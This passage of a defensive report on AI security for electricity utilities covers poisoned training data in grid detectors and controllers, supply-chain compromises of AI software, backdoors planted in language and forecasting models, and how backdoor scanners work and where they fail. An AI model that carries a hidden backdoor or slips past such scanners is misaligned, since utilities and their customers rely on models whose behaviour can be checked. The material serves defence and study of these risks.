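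Controllers that don't use reinforcement learning are also at risk. *Data-Driven Control and Data-Poisoning attacks in Buildings* (2021) examines a method that calculates a building's controller directly from recorded data. The paper's tests used a digital replica of the KTH Live-In Lab, a real building. According to the paper, poisoned data could reduce a building's energy efficiency.

### Electricity-theft detectors

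Attack detectors also learn from past records, which can include attacks that nobody noticed. If a utility misses a customer who tampers with a meter, it will record that customer's readings as genuine. The next detector then learns that such readings are normal, without anyone having to break into the training database.

In *Robust Electricity Theft Detection Against Data Poisoning Attacks in Smart Grids*, Takiddin, Ismail and colleagues used half-hourly readings from 3,000 Irish homes over 18 months to measure how data poisoning affects theft detection. The readings were real, but the researchers simulated the thefts using six patterns. They labelled some of the thefts as honest use, so that up to 30% of customers had false labels in the training data.

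In a comparison of seven existing kinds of detector, an autoencoder performed best. An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress normal records and reconstruct them. It reconstructs unfamiliar records badly, and a large reconstruction error raises an alarm. If thefts are mixed in with the normal training records, the autoencoder learns to reconstruct those as well.

As a defence, the researchers propose a sequential ensemble, in which the autoencoder passes its output to two further networks that check for remaining signs of theft. They also tried running the three networks in parallel and averaging their outputs.

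| Detector | Thefts detected, correct labels | Thefts detected, 30% false labels | False alarms, correct labels | False alarms, 30% false labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 82.2% | 66.8% | 17.6% | 33.3% |
| Autoencoder | 94.1% | 80.8% | 5.2% | 18.4% |
| Averaged ensemble | 94.6% | 81.3% | 4.8% | 17.8% |
| Sequential ensemble | 95.2% | 92.2% | 2.9% | 5.8% |

The sequential ensemble lost 3 percentage points of detection, and the autoencoder lost about 13. Averaging gave almost no protection, presumably because all three networks had learned from the same false labels. Detectors trained on all customers together also did better than separate detectors for each customer. The autoencoder, for example, fell to 76.7% when trained separately and to 80.8% when trained on all customers.

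Most customers are honest, so even a low false-alarm rate can lead to many wasted inspections. Suppose 100 of 10,000 records are thefts. With 30% false labels, the autoencoder would catch 81 thefts and wrongly flag about 1,820 honest records, while the sequential ensemble would catch 92 and wrongly flag about 570. Inspectors would make far fewer wasted visits with the ensemble, but most of their visits would still be to honest customers.

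Ordinary mistakes would also produce far fewer than 30% false labels. Takiddin and colleagues justify their levels by noting that existing detectors miss up to 20% of thefts. But if 1% of customers steal and the utility misses a fifth of them, only about 0.2% of the customers it considers honest are thieves. Even the 10% level, at which the autoencoder's detection rate fell from 94.1% to 90.2%, is a severe test.

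### Classifying events on local lines

Electricity networks have many brief disturbances, and engineers want to know where each one began. *Poisoning Attack against Event Classification in Distribution Synchrophasor Measurements*, by Kamal, Shahsavari and Mohsenian-Rad, studies a classifier that decides whether a disturbance started on a particular local line or elsewhere. The classifier uses data from two micro-PMUs, which are phasor sensors for local networks that typically report 120 times a second. Unlike most work in this field, the study used real measurements and a classifier that engineers had already tried in practice.

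The classifier was a support vector machine, which draws a boundary between two groups of examples with as wide a margin as possible. The researchers assumed that the attacker knew the model and its training data fully, and they added false examples in shares of up to 30%. Accuracy fell further with a curved boundary than with a straight one, although curved boundaries are preferable when the data are clean. A wider margin, which tolerates more misclassified training examples, also reduced the loss of accuracy. An engineer might therefore accept slightly lower accuracy on clean data in return for a simpler model that is less affected by poisoning.

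Their method for detecting poisoning does not require anyone to know which examples are true. It trains the classifier on all the data, removes some examples at random, trains it again, and calculates

P = area where the two classifiers disagree / total area

The software repeats this many times and records the largest P. With clean data, no small group of examples should have much influence on the boundary. In one test, the software removed 40 of 250 examples each time. The largest P was 0.014 for the clean dataset and 0.054 for one with 16% false examples. The result settled after about 300 repetitions, which is manageable for such a small model. Changing the number of removed examples also gave a rough estimate of how many examples in the dataset were false.

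A more common approach, which searches for outliers before training, did badly in the same test because it marked too many genuine events as suspicious.

The retraining method raises an alarm but does not restore the classifier's accuracy, so a utility would still have to find the false examples. It would also need to set an alarm threshold, which Kamal and colleagues could do easily because they had a clean dataset for comparison. Retraining a large neural network 300 times would take a lot of computation.

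In *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Jean and Kuniyilh (2026) report that poisoning 10% of the training data produced a working backdoor in models that detect and locate faults in utility systems. That share is far larger than in the language-model experiments, but this does not mean a smaller share would be safe.

### A graph autoencoder for false measurements

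Residual tests can miss false measurements that agree with the network's equations, so researchers have trained models to recognise them. As with theft detectors, the training data may include past attacks recorded as normal operation because residual tests missed them.

In *Robust Graph Autoencoder-Based Detection of False Data Injection Attacks Against Data Poisoning*, Takiddin, Ismail and colleagues (2023) built an autoencoder that accounts for how buses connect and how measurements change over time. They simulated grids with 14, 39 and 118 buses, each in ten layouts, with six months of power flows based on Texas demand patterns. In the main experiments, they trained each detector on seven layouts and tested it on two others. Up to 30% of the supposedly normal training records were undetected attacks.

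The table gives the change in each rate as the share of false labels rose from zero to 30%.

| Detector | Attacks detected, 14 buses | False alarms, 14 buses | Attacks detected, 118 buses | False alarms, 118 buses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical forecasting model (ARIMA) | 61.3% to 34.9% | 46.4% to 71.9% | 66.1% to 47.9% | 42.1% to 60.2% |
| Sequential ensemble | 82.8% to 69.0% | 14.5% to 28.1% | 87.9% to 78.0% | 10.1% to 19.5% |
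| Standard graph network | 89.7% to 79.5% | 7.9% to 18.5% | 96.1% to 87.2% | 2.6% to 11.1% |
| Graph autoencoder | 93.2% to 90.0% | 5.0% to 8.4% | 99.1% to 97.5% | 0.3% to 2.2% |

The graph autoencoder lost 1.6 to 3.2 percentage points of detection, while the standard graph network lost 9 to 10. If the autoencoder checked the 118-bus grid once every 15 minutes, it would raise about two false alarms a day with 30% false labels, compared with one every three or four days with correct labels. The standard network would raise about eleven a day.

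Some of the other detectors were weak baselines. ARIMA did little better than guessing even with correct labels, so the standard graph network is the more useful comparison.

The sequential ensemble's result is more troubling, because this type of detector lost only 3 points in the theft study but between 10 and 14 here. Its robustness evidently depended on the task, so a buyer cannot assume that a defence tested on household meters will work on measurements from the high-voltage grid.

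Variety in the training data also made a large difference. The graph autoencoder detected 86.3% of attacks when trained on a single layout of the 14-bus grid with correct labels, but 90.0% when trained on seven layouts with 30% false labels. Utilities change their network layout for maintenance and repairs, so a detector trained on only one layout could fail even without poisoning.

### How much weight the evidence can bear

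Most of these results come from simulations of small grids. The largest grid in the detector and dispatch studies had 200 buses, while state-estimation software has handled grids with 70,000. In the studies that used real measurements, the researchers created the thefts or the poisoned examples themselves. None of the studies documents a poisoned model in use at a utility.

Simulation can make an attack look easier than it would be. In *Attacking Learning-based Models in Smart Grids*, a dissertation from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, Sánchez Collado (2026) points out that grid data follow electrical laws, timing constraints and communication standards. Changes to the data that ignore these would be unrealistic, so Sánchez Collado calls for experiments that respect them instead of arbitrary edits to a table of numbers. The dissertation's experiments used grid testbeds and included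 poisoned intrusion detectors and power-quality classifiers. They come closer to operating conditions than simulation does, but do not fully reproduce a working control room.

Assumptions about the attacker also vary. The dispatch and event-classification studies assume an attacker who knows a great deal about the model or its data. Kamal and colleagues describe this as a worst-case analysis, which gives an upper bound on the harm. This is a reasonable way to test a defence, but it gives little indication of how likely an attack is. *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* (2021) argues that attackers would find it hard to compromise a learned controller directly, partly because operators often keep a secure copy of the control algorithm, and are more likely to falsify the controller's inputs. This is a fair objection to some model-poisoning scenarios,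 but a secure copy does not help if the model learned from bad data before the operator stored it. Attackers also need no access to the model to mislabel records, as in the detector studies.

Other researchers can rarely check published results on attacks against grid models. *Attacking Learning-based Models in Smart Grids* (Sánchez, Elbez and Hagenmeyer, 2024) reviewed 34 papers on attacks by poisoning and other methods. Only four provided code for the attack, and three of those had missing files or modules. The reviewers obtained the fourth on request, ran it, and found results consistent with the paper's claims. For another paper, the author had offered to share materials but could not supply them when asked.

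Researchers have good reason to be careful about releasing attack code, but that reason applies much less to defences, clean datasets and the settings needed to repeat a test. Without these, a utility cannot easily tell whether a reported improvement comes from the defence or from a favourable choice of data.

Agah and colleagues report that researchers have also studied poisoning of neural dispatch models less than evasion. Bhattacharjee, Islam and Abedzadeh, in *Robust Anomaly based Attack Detection in Smart Grids under Data Poisoning Attacks*, noted a similar lack of poisoning studies on detectors for smart-meter networks. With so few experiments on each application, one unusual dataset can shape what appears to be known.

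The figures are therefore more useful for comparing designs than for predicting losses. Hard constraints have the strongest support because part of the evidence is mathematical. If the limits and inputs are correct, a model that can only produce feasible schedules will not break those limits, whatever it learned. The robust detectors are supported only by tests, so a utility that wants to use one should repeat those tests with its own measurements, several network layouts and a realistic share of false labels, and should count false alarms as well as missed attacks.

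## Compromised models, software and updates from suppliers

Even a utility whose own records are faultless can install a model that someone else has corrupted, because the product usually contains work by several companies, some of them unknown to the buyer.

### From public data to a finished product

Suppose a utility buys software that finds damaged insulators in drone photographs of its power lines. A technology company first trains a general image model on millions of public pictures. A specialist vendor downloads this base model and retrains its final layers on a few thousand labelled photographs of power lines. An industrial software company then builds the adapted model into an inspection product, along with software libraries, a database and a link to its cloud service. The utility installs the product and receives updates several times a year.

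Each company in this chain mainly knows the one it bought from. The utility has a contract with the industrial company, which may know little about the vendor's photographs and nothing about the pictures used to train the base model. Since the vendor retrained only the final layers, a defect in the base model can still reach the utility.

Updates repeat part of the process. One update might correct a display error and the next might install a newer base model, but the utility may see only a new version number in both cases.

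### The six components

In March 2026, Australia's cybersecurity agency published *Artificial intelligence and machine learning: Supply chain risks and mitigations* with partner agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The guidance divides the AI supply chain into six components, which the table illustrates with the insulator example.

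| Component | In the insulator example | What a compromise could affect |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Public pictures and the vendor's labelled photographs | What the model learns, and so its accuracy in general or for one kind of damage |
| Model | The base model and the adapted version | The model's answers, or the computer that opens the model file |
| Software | Libraries that train and run the model | Anything the software can reach, including passwords, data and other models |
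| Infrastructure | Cloud servers and networks | Stored data and models, and whether the service works at all |
| Hardware | Processors, with their drivers and built-in control software (firmware) | The model while it runs |
| Third-party services | Hosting, data labelling and maintenance | Any of the other five, through the provider's access |

The agencies see most infrastructure and hardware risks as the same as those of ordinary computers. They give more space to data and models, where the risks are less familiar. They also warn that when several companies share the work, nobody may be sure who is responsible for security. In the example, the vendor and the industrial company might each assume that the other is testing new versions of the model.

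Under the guidance, each organisation decides which component to protect first. The best-documented incidents so far involve software, although most research on poisoning is about data and models.

### Unsafe files and harmful models

People use "malicious model" for two problems. One is a model file that contains ordinary malware, which attacks the computer that opens it. The other is a model that runs normally but has learned harmful behaviour through data poisoning or model poisoning.

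The first problem is that opening a model file in some formats can run an attacker's code. Serialisation converts the objects that hold a model's parameters and structure in memory into a file that people can store or send. Some formats, including Python's widely used pickle format, save instructions for rebuilding the objects, and the program that opens the file follows those instructions. They can include commands unrelated to the model, which can run before the model has made any predictions.

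A weight-only format stores just the model's parameters, with their names and dimensions. The user's own software supplies the model's structure and loads the parameters into it, so the file contains no code to run. The agencies recommend such formats wherever possible and note that they rarely have significant drawbacks. The protection covers only the parameter file. Any installation scripts or data-preparation code supplied with the model can still do harm, and the software that reads the file still needs security updates.

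A file that is safe to open can still contain a bad model. A weight-only file for the three-parameter load forecaster described earlier would hold w₀, w₁ and w₂. If w₁, the extra demand for each degree of temperature, should be 10 MW and the file contains 8 MW, the file will open normally, but the forecast at 35°C will be 70 MW too low.

| | Malware in a model file | Harmful behaviour in a model |
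|---|---|---|
| What is wrong | The file contains malicious code | The parameters produce harmful answers |
| When the harm starts | Usually when someone opens the file | When the model runs, perhaps only for certain inputs |
| What is at risk | The computer and everything it can reach | Forecasts, alarms, schedules or advice |
| Does a weight-only format help? | Yes | No |
| Most direct check | Malware scan | Tests of the model's behaviour |

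A supplier's clean malware scan suggests that the model file contains no malicious code, but it gives almost no information about whether the model will forecast correctly on a public holiday.

The agencies cite research from 2025 which found that people were still uploading malicious files to popular model-sharing sites, and that the sites' security checks did not flag them. The guidance does not name the sites, count the files or identify anyone who opened one. The finding is evidence that downloading an unknown model is risky, but it does not show how often this has harmed anyone.

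### The TeamPCP compromises

The most serious recent supply-chain campaign to reach AI software began in March 2026, when attackers known as TeamPCP released malicious versions of Trivy, an open-source security tool maintained by Aqua Security. Trivy searches software for known vulnerabilities, and many developers run it automatically whenever they build a new version of their own product.

CSA Singapore's *Ongoing 'TeamPCP' Supply-Chain Campaign* (2026), a government advisory dated 27 March, also listed compromised products from the security company Checkmarx and the communications company Telnyx, and several groups of JavaScript packages. The malware stole passwords and digital keys that give access to other systems.

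The list also included LiteLLM, a software library that lets a program use language models from many providers through one interface. On 24 March, two malicious versions appeared on PyPI, the main public store of Python software. According to LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* (2026), the versions were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI blocked them, and the developers traced the problem to the compromised Trivy scanner.

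Popular software can be downloaded many times in 40 minutes. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026), from Mozilla.ai, reports that LiteLLM is downloaded more than 95 million times a month, an average of about 88,000 downloads every 40 minutes. The number of people who received a malicious version was probably much lower, because many projects keep using a fixed older version and automated systems download the same package repeatedly. Even so, it was unlikely that anyone would notice the problem before many computers had installed the malicious version.

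LiteLLM and PyPI deleted both versions the same day. The developers and an independent security firm checked the previous 20 versions and found no sign of compromise. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the developers published checksums for the verified versions and released a clean new version on 30 March, using a rebuilt release process with isolated environments and stronger security checks.

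Removing the malicious software from the store did not undo the theft. The Trivy team also acted within a day, but Kaspersky's *Supply chain attack via Trivy and LiteLLM* notes that the attackers had by then gained access to many users' systems. CSA Singapore therefore told anyone who had installed or run an affected version to treat all credentials that version could access as exposed and replace them immediately.

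*Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged* (Otto, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 organisations were eventually affected. Australian police charged two men with a total of 14 offences on 26 August 2026.

These notices describe stolen credentials and do not report altered models. The incident still matters for model security because such credentials can open the cloud storage where a company keeps its training data and finished models. A company that lost them would have reason to check those files as well as change its passwords. A utility could also be affected without choosing LiteLLM itself, if its chatbot supplier used the library.

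### Other bad updates from official sources

In May 2026, a different set of malicious packages included one published under the name of Mistral, a French developer of language models. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) on the Mistral package reports more than 170 malicious JavaScript packages and two Python ones. LiteLLM was not affected this time because it connects to Mistral's service directly and had never installed the package, which shows the value of using as few outside components as possible.

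In an earlier case, in July 2025, an attacker inserted malicious instructions into the official version of Amazon Q Developer, an assistant that helps programmers write code. *The Invisible Backbone*, an August 2026 policy report from Americans for Responsible Innovation, puts the number of installations at 964,000. The instructions contained a mistake and did not run, so this figure is not a count of users harmed. The advocacy group cites the case in arguing that the US government should designate AI as critical infrastructure.

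The agencies' guidance mentions one more incident, from 2024, in which people who installed a compromised AI library unknowingly installed software that mined cryptocurrency.

The agencies advise buyers to get data and models from reputable sources, but warn that this does not remove all risk. In the LiteLLM and Amazon cases, customers who followed that advice would still have been exposed, because the bad version came through the official channel. Waiting a few days before installing a routine update would have avoided the LiteLLM problem. But waiting is also risky when an update fixes a flaw that attackers already exploit, so a utility needs a faster procedure for urgent security updates than for new features.

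### Hardware beneath the model

While a model runs, its parameters are in the computer's memory, which several layers of software and hardware control. In October 2026, the security firm Eclypsium published research concluding that an attacker could change a model's behaviour by tampering with firmware or the host computer's software (Geller, 2026, *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*). A programming assistant, for instance, might start to produce less secure code.

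Geller presents Eclypsium's findings as an underappreciated risk, not as news of an attack. There were no victims, and there was no single faulty product to repair. An attacker who already controls the host computer can also do damage in many simpler ways, so this risk probably shouldn't be a utility's first concern.

The research qualifies the usual advice about checking files. A utility may confirm that a stored model file is exactly the one its supplier sent, but that check won't detect changes to the parameters in memory. The joint guidance recommends the same precautions as for other important computers: accepting only signed drivers and firmware, using verified boot (which checks the software as the machine starts), keeping logs, and managing the hardware over a separate network.

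### What is on record for energy

None of the government guidance, grid studies or incident reports cited so far identifies a poisoned or backdoored model in use at a utility. *Securing the Modern Grid*, an Idaho National Laboratory report (Culler, Stolworthy and colleagues, 2025), similarly concludes that the worst scenarios security researchers have described for digital grid equipment in general remain largely theoretical, and that researchers have mostly demonstrated them in laboratories, not on working grids.

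The joint guidance describes the poisoning of AI training data by attackers as confirmed and already happening, and adds that research from 2025 found several organisations that had been victims. But it identifies no victim, dataset or damaged model for either claim. For the first, it refers readers to the *AI Data Security* guidance of May 2025, which mainly gives advice on protecting data and does not investigate particular attacks. For the second, it does not name the research.

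The agencies may have evidence they cannot publish. But "poisoning" covers very different events, from the corruption of a commercial model to artists altering their pictures to spoil them for AI training. Without details, a utility cannot tell which the agencies mean, or whether anything similar could happen to a load-forecasting model. The statement is a reason to take precautions, but it is too vague to show how likely an attack on a grid model is.

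The absence of known cases is not strong evidence of safety either. Stolen passwords and malicious packages leave traces that investigators know how to look for. A poisoned forecasting model may only seem inaccurate, and an engineer who retrains it on newer data may fix the problem without learning its cause. Known incidents therefore tend to overstate the share of attacks that involve ordinary malware. Even so, ordinary malware may well be more common, because criminals can make money quickly from stolen credentials, and it is harder to see how they would profit from a slightly wrong demand forecast.

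### The 2018 attack on a forecasting supplier

Song and Wang introduce their work on falsified load data by mentioning an apparent exception, a 2018 cyberattack on a major American provider of load forecasts. They do not name the company or cite a source.

They probably mean Energy Services Group, a Massachusetts company attacked on 29 March 2018. The year and type of business match, though no source confirms the connection. The company handled billing, scheduling and data exchange for gas pipelines and electricity companies. According to *Cyberattack bleeds into utility space with billing delays*, a Bloomberg report in Providence Business News, it also supplied the demand models that electricity retailers used to decide how much power to buy.

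The attack caused an outage. *Attack on natural gas network shows rising cyberthreat* (Sobczak, 2018) reports that at least five major energy companies cut their connections to the supplier. People familiar with the response suspected ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Duke Energy stopped using the system, and some of its customers in Ohio faced late or partial bills. Gas and electricity kept flowing normally, and PJM, which operates the grid in a large part of the eastern United States, reported no effect. SC Media's *Cyberattack knocks Energy Services Group offline* quotes the company's statement that it had restored its systems and was testing them before bringing all customers back.

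Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone altered a demand model or the data behind it. If Song and Wang meant this incident, it is an example of a supplier becoming unavailable, not of data poisoning.

It does show how a supplier's problem can affect the electricity market. An industry consultant told Bloomberg that without the demand models, retailers might buy too much or too little power, and that a failure lasting weeks could cause large swings in wholesale prices. The outage was obvious, and retailers in Texas used manual workarounds until the service returned. A retailer that received a plausible but wrong forecast would have had no reason to use them.

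### One supplier for many utilities

Energy Services Group had between 51 and 200 employees but served more than 300 energy companies, which together had over 9 million customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *IBM Vet Leads Company Behind Pipeline System Shut by Attack* (2018).

Newer grid software can be just as concentrated. Culler and colleagues describe an American project in which 42 electricity cooperatives in four states, with more than a million customers, are to share a single platform for coordinating batteries, solar panels and flexible demand. Suppliers of digital grid equipment also need ongoing connections to their customers for updates, remote diagnosis and technical support. A faulty update could therefore reach many utilities at about the same time.

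A shared fault is worse than separate faults because the errors do not cancel. Suppose each of 42 utilities has a typical forecast error of 10 MW. If their errors are independent, some will be too high and others too low, and the typical error in the total is

10 × √42 ≈ 65 MW

If all 42 use the same faulty model and it makes every forecast 10 MW too low, the total is too low by

10 × 42 = 420 MW

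Each utility would see only an ordinary error of 10 MW. The grid operator would see a shortfall more than six times as large as usual and would have to cover it from reserves. Real forecasts fall between the two cases, since neighbouring utilities share weather and often the same errors in the weather forecast.

Concentration also has advantages. A small cooperative could not afford to examine a model thoroughly, but a platform that serves 42 of them can employ specialists and send a correction to everyone at once. If sharing made a successful attack much less likely, the average loss could fall even though the worst possible loss rose. That would be a good trade for a bill-payment chatbot. It is less attractive for software that controls equipment, because a grid can usually cope more easily with a problem at one utility than with the same problem at dozens. A supplier can reduce the danger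 by sending each update to a few customers first.

Buying from different vendors provides less variety than it seems to. Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that only a handful of companies build the foundation models (large general-purpose models) behind most AI tools, and that their training data overlap considerably. Two utilities with different chatbots may therefore have the same base model. NIST calls this dependence on the same models an algorithmic monoculture and warns that it makes simultaneous failures more likely. Culler and colleagues describe a related problem with grid equipment, where companies sell other manufacturers' products under their own brand and buyers cannot easily find out who made the parts.

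The problem is less severe for load-forecasting models that utilities train on their own records. Those models may share software libraries but not most of their parameters, so a corrupted record at one company does not affect the models at others.

### Hosted and open-weight models

A utility can rent access to a hosted language model, which runs on the provider's computers and answers questions sent over a network. It can also run its own copy of an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the parameters for anyone to download. Many of the most capable open-weight models come from Chinese companies.

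Running a downloaded copy of a model gives the utility control over changes. It can store the exact version it tested, confirm later that the file has not changed, and use the model on a network with no internet connection. Confidential documents can stay within the company. But the utility must do the work that a provider would otherwise do, such as securing the computers, installing corrections and watching for misuse. Smaller utilities may not have the staff for that.

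With a hosted model, the provider does this work, probably with a larger security team than any utility has. But the customer cannot examine the parameters and may not know when the provider changes them, so earlier test results might not apply to the model now in service. The joint guidance suggests that the contract cover matters such as the right to audit the provider, where data is stored and whether the provider may train on it. A utility could also require the provider to give notice before changing the model.

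A model with published parameters is still hard to inspect. The developer may not have released the training data, and nobody can find a backdoor by reading billions of parameters the way a programmer might find a suspicious line of code. Anyone can also modify an open-weight model and upload it under a similar name, so it matters where a copy came from as well as who first trained the model.

Chinese AI models raise questions that grid owners already face when they buy Chinese equipment. Culler and colleagues estimate that Chinese manufacturers produce 70% to 90% of essential grid components such as inverters, batteries and control systems. They are particularly concerned about a 2021 Chinese rule that requires companies to report security flaws in their products to the government within two days, because the state could learn of a weakness before customers can fix it. It is less clear how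 such a rule would apply to the behaviour of an AI model.

These concerns about a government's influence over a supplier are reasonable, but they are not evidence that anyone has tampered with a particular model. A model from elsewhere is not necessarily safe either. Developers in every country train on public web text that outsiders can write, and Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents, so a developer could release a poisoned model without knowing it.

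A buyer who chooses an American or European vendor to avoid Chinese models may still get one, because the vendor can legally build its product on a Chinese open-weight model if the licence allows. The buyer therefore has to ask which base model the product contains, which version it is, and who has modified it since. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) is meant to record this information.

How thoroughly a utility checks a model should depend on what the model will do. If it drafts replies to billing questions and a person reads them before they go out, the utility might reasonably accept a well-known model of any origin after ordinary tests. If its output can affect equipment, the utility should test the exact version it plans to use, limit what the model can access, and apply the same standard to every supplier.

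## Checking data and models for tampering

A model file can contain a backdoor even if it is exactly what the supplier sent. A faulty model can also pass every accuracy test if none of the tests activates the fault. Utilities therefore need several kinds of check, and it makes sense to start with those that need the fewest resources. The table lists them in the order a utility would normally apply them.

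| Check | What it examines | What it can establish | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance records | History of a dataset or model | Who supplied and changed each part | Errors already present at the source |
| Hashes and signatures | Contents of a file | Nobody has changed the file since signing | Faults in the file when the supplier signed it |
| AIBOM | List of components | Whether a product contains a component with a known problem | Unknown problems and unlisted components |
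| Quarantine | New files on an isolated computer | Whether a file does anything suspicious when opened | Harmful behaviour that a model has learned |
| Data screening | Training records | Which records are impossible or unusual | False records that look ordinary |
| Behavioural tests | Answers to chosen inputs | Accuracy in the situations tested | Behaviour that no test input activates |
| Backdoor scanning | Parameters and responses | Signs of the kinds of backdoor the scanner looks for | Other kinds of backdoor |
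| Comparison of models | Differences between independent models' answers | At least one model is wrong | Errors that the models share |
| Monitoring in use | Live inputs and outputs | Something unusual is happening | Errors that look plausible |

### Provenance, hashes and signatures

A provenance record shows where data came from, who changed it, and which data, software and settings went into each version of a model. It is most useful after something has gone wrong. If a manufacturer announces that one batch of meters read too high, a utility with good records can find every model trained on data from those meters. Without such records, it would have to suspect all its models.

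Hashes and signatures protect the files themselves. The supplier signs a model by calculating the file's hash and using a secret key to turn it into a signature. The utility then uses the supplier's public key to check that the signature matches the file. If they match, nobody has changed the file since the holder of the secret key signed it.

A signed model, like signed data, may have been faulty from the start. If a vendor trains a load forecaster on poisoned data and signs the result, the signature will still be valid. According to the joint guidance from Australia, New Zealand and six other countries, methods that track every change to a dataset since its creation are still under development.

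The guidance also recommends reproducible builds, in which the supplier provides the components and instructions, and the customer builds the product and compares the result with the supplier's version. This takes seconds for a three-parameter load forecaster, but for a large language model it would mean repeating the training, which no utility could afford.

Once a model version passes its checks, the utility can add it to a registry of approved models. Staff then have to compare the installed file with the registry after each update, or the registry will soon list models that are no longer in use.

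### The AI bill of materials

An AIBOM for the insulator-inspection product described earlier would name the base model and its version, the vendor's labelled photographs and the software libraries. If someone finds a problem in the base model, the utility can search its AIBOMs for every product that uses the model. The joint guidance advises organisations to require an AIBOM from suppliers, along with a software bill of materials (SBOM), the equivalent list for ordinary software.

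Energy companies' experience with SBOMs suggests that this will take more work than it seems. *Energy Sector SBOM and HBOM Quarterly Working Group* (Erbes and Tate, 2025) lists seven obstacles to using SBOMs on a large scale. Suppliers give the same component different names, and the standards can be interpreted in different ways. Buyers struggle to judge whether an SBOM is good enough for their purpose, or to work out which devices contain a piece of embedded software.

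A product that matches a known flaw may not be vulnerable, so staff may spend time and money on a problem they do not have. Erbes and Tate add that much of the research uses small, carefully chosen collections, which are a poor guide to managing thousands of products that change with every update.

AIBOMs will probably have the same problems. Even an accurate one may be uninformative. For example, a buyer learns almost nothing about a model's training data from an entry that lists it only as "public web pages".

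### Quarantine and data screening

New data and models should go first to an isolated computer, where staff can open and scan them without endangering other systems. This works well against malicious code but is unlikely to reveal a learned backdoor.

Data screening checks for impossible values, duplicates, gaps and readings that disagree with a second source. It includes the methods for cleaning load data described earlier. According to the joint guidance, preventing data tampering is often more effective than detecting it.

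Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues (2026) write in *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* that the pattern that activates a backdoor in a time-series model is usually hard to spot, even for someone who has the poisoned data and checks it by eye, with simple statistics or with anomaly detection. The person checking a model often does not have the data, because a subcontractor trained the model or several organisations trained it together.

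### Why ordinary tests miss rare behaviour

Behavioural tests compare a model's answers with known correct ones. They are good at finding common faults. If a share p of all inputs activates a fault, the chance that n randomly chosen tests include at least one of those inputs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a utility tests a forecaster on 8,760 randomly chosen hours, a fault that affects one hour in a hundred is practically certain to appear, while one that affects one hour in a million has a less than 1% chance of appearing. A backdoor activated by a feature that never occurs in ordinary data will not appear, however many tests of this kind the utility runs.

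If n random tests find no failures, a tester can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n, or 0.034% for 8,760 tests. But this limit applies only to inputs like those in the tests, and the input that activates a backdoor may be nothing like them.

Letting a language model write freely is also a poor way to find a backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers collected 512 unprompted outputs from a backdoored model. Only one was related to the hidden behaviour, and that text would not have activated the backdoor.

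Testers can find more of a model's ordinary weaknesses by including holidays, storms, sensor failures and missing data in their tests, but this would reveal a backdoor only by luck. The joint guidance advises testers to protect the integrity of their reference data.

### The Mjölnir testbed

Small utilities may lack the staff to design adversarial tests, but they can apply to use Mjölnir, the testbed that the Department of Energy and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory launched in April 2026. It is also open to grid operators, equipment vendors, AI suppliers, national laboratories, research institutions and other qualified organisations.

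Mjölnir tests models used for energy operations, planning and grid management. According to the Department of Energy, the results indicate how likely a model is to behave incorrectly or unsafely or to expose sensitive data, and how it performs when something fails or an attacker compromises it.

The launch announcement contains no test results and does not mention searching for backdoors or examining training data. A model that resists manipulated inputs very well could still have learned from false records, so a utility worried about poisoning should ask whether the tests cover poisoning.

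A second testbed, Stormbreaker, followed in July 2026 for language models and AI agents. The Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) describes its two methods. Users can change one or more parts of the system, such as the instructions or the available tools, and measure the effect, or they can make a task steadily harder until the model fails. This should show an assistant's limits better than a fixed list of questions, but this announcement includes no results either.

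### How backdoor scanners work

A scanner looks for signs of a backdoor without knowing what the backdoor does. Much of the evidence on scanners comes from TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. NIST and other evaluators gave research teams collections of clean and backdoored models and scored how well the teams told them apart. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes the two main approaches.

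Weight analysis checks a model's parameters for statistical oddities without running the model. It is fast, and works best on small models when the tester has known examples for comparison. Trigger inversion runs the model many times to search for the input feature, or trigger, that would activate hidden behaviour. It takes far more computing but was arguably more successful, especially as the models grew larger.

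One of the programme's main measures was the AUC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1. Trigger inversion's best scores were between 0.86 and 0.93 in the image-classification rounds and 1.00 in the language-model round. It scored only 0.71 in a round on models that identify malicious network traffic, which are closer to what utilities use.

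Four detectors had a perfect score in the language-model round. The evaluators then tried them on another 12 backdoored models that were not in the official test. The scores varied widely, and the worst was close to chance. A vendor's claim of perfect detection therefore means little unless the buyer knows which models the vendor tested.

BAIT, one of the winning detectors, had an average AUC of 0.98 in its developers' own tests on 125 language models, about half of them backdoored. Older methods adapted to the same task averaged 0.61. Reese and colleagues still describe large language models as an unsolved security problem, because there are too many possible inputs to search and backdoors are becoming subtler. TrojAI did not cover the largest models or AI agents.

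The programme also found that clean models can develop something like a backdoor. An image model that has only seen cows on grass may rely on the grass to identify them. Scanners sometimes flag such shortcuts, which Reese and colleagues call natural trojans. These count as false alarms in a search for tampering, but they may be real faults that the owner should correct.

Detectors also transferred poorly between types of model, so one that works on chatbots may be useless on a load forecaster. Many were sensitive to ordinary training settings.

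### Results from 2026 on language models

Several scanners have appeared since TrojAI's tests. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents one for open-weight language models that needs no prior knowledge of the backdoor. *EntropyScan* (2026) examines models that handle both pictures and text. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) looks for unusual changes in the parameters of fine-tuned language models.

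| Scanner | Models tested | Backdoored models found | Clean models flagged | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 270 million to 14 billion parameters | No rate in the announcement | "Low", with no rate | The model's parameters |
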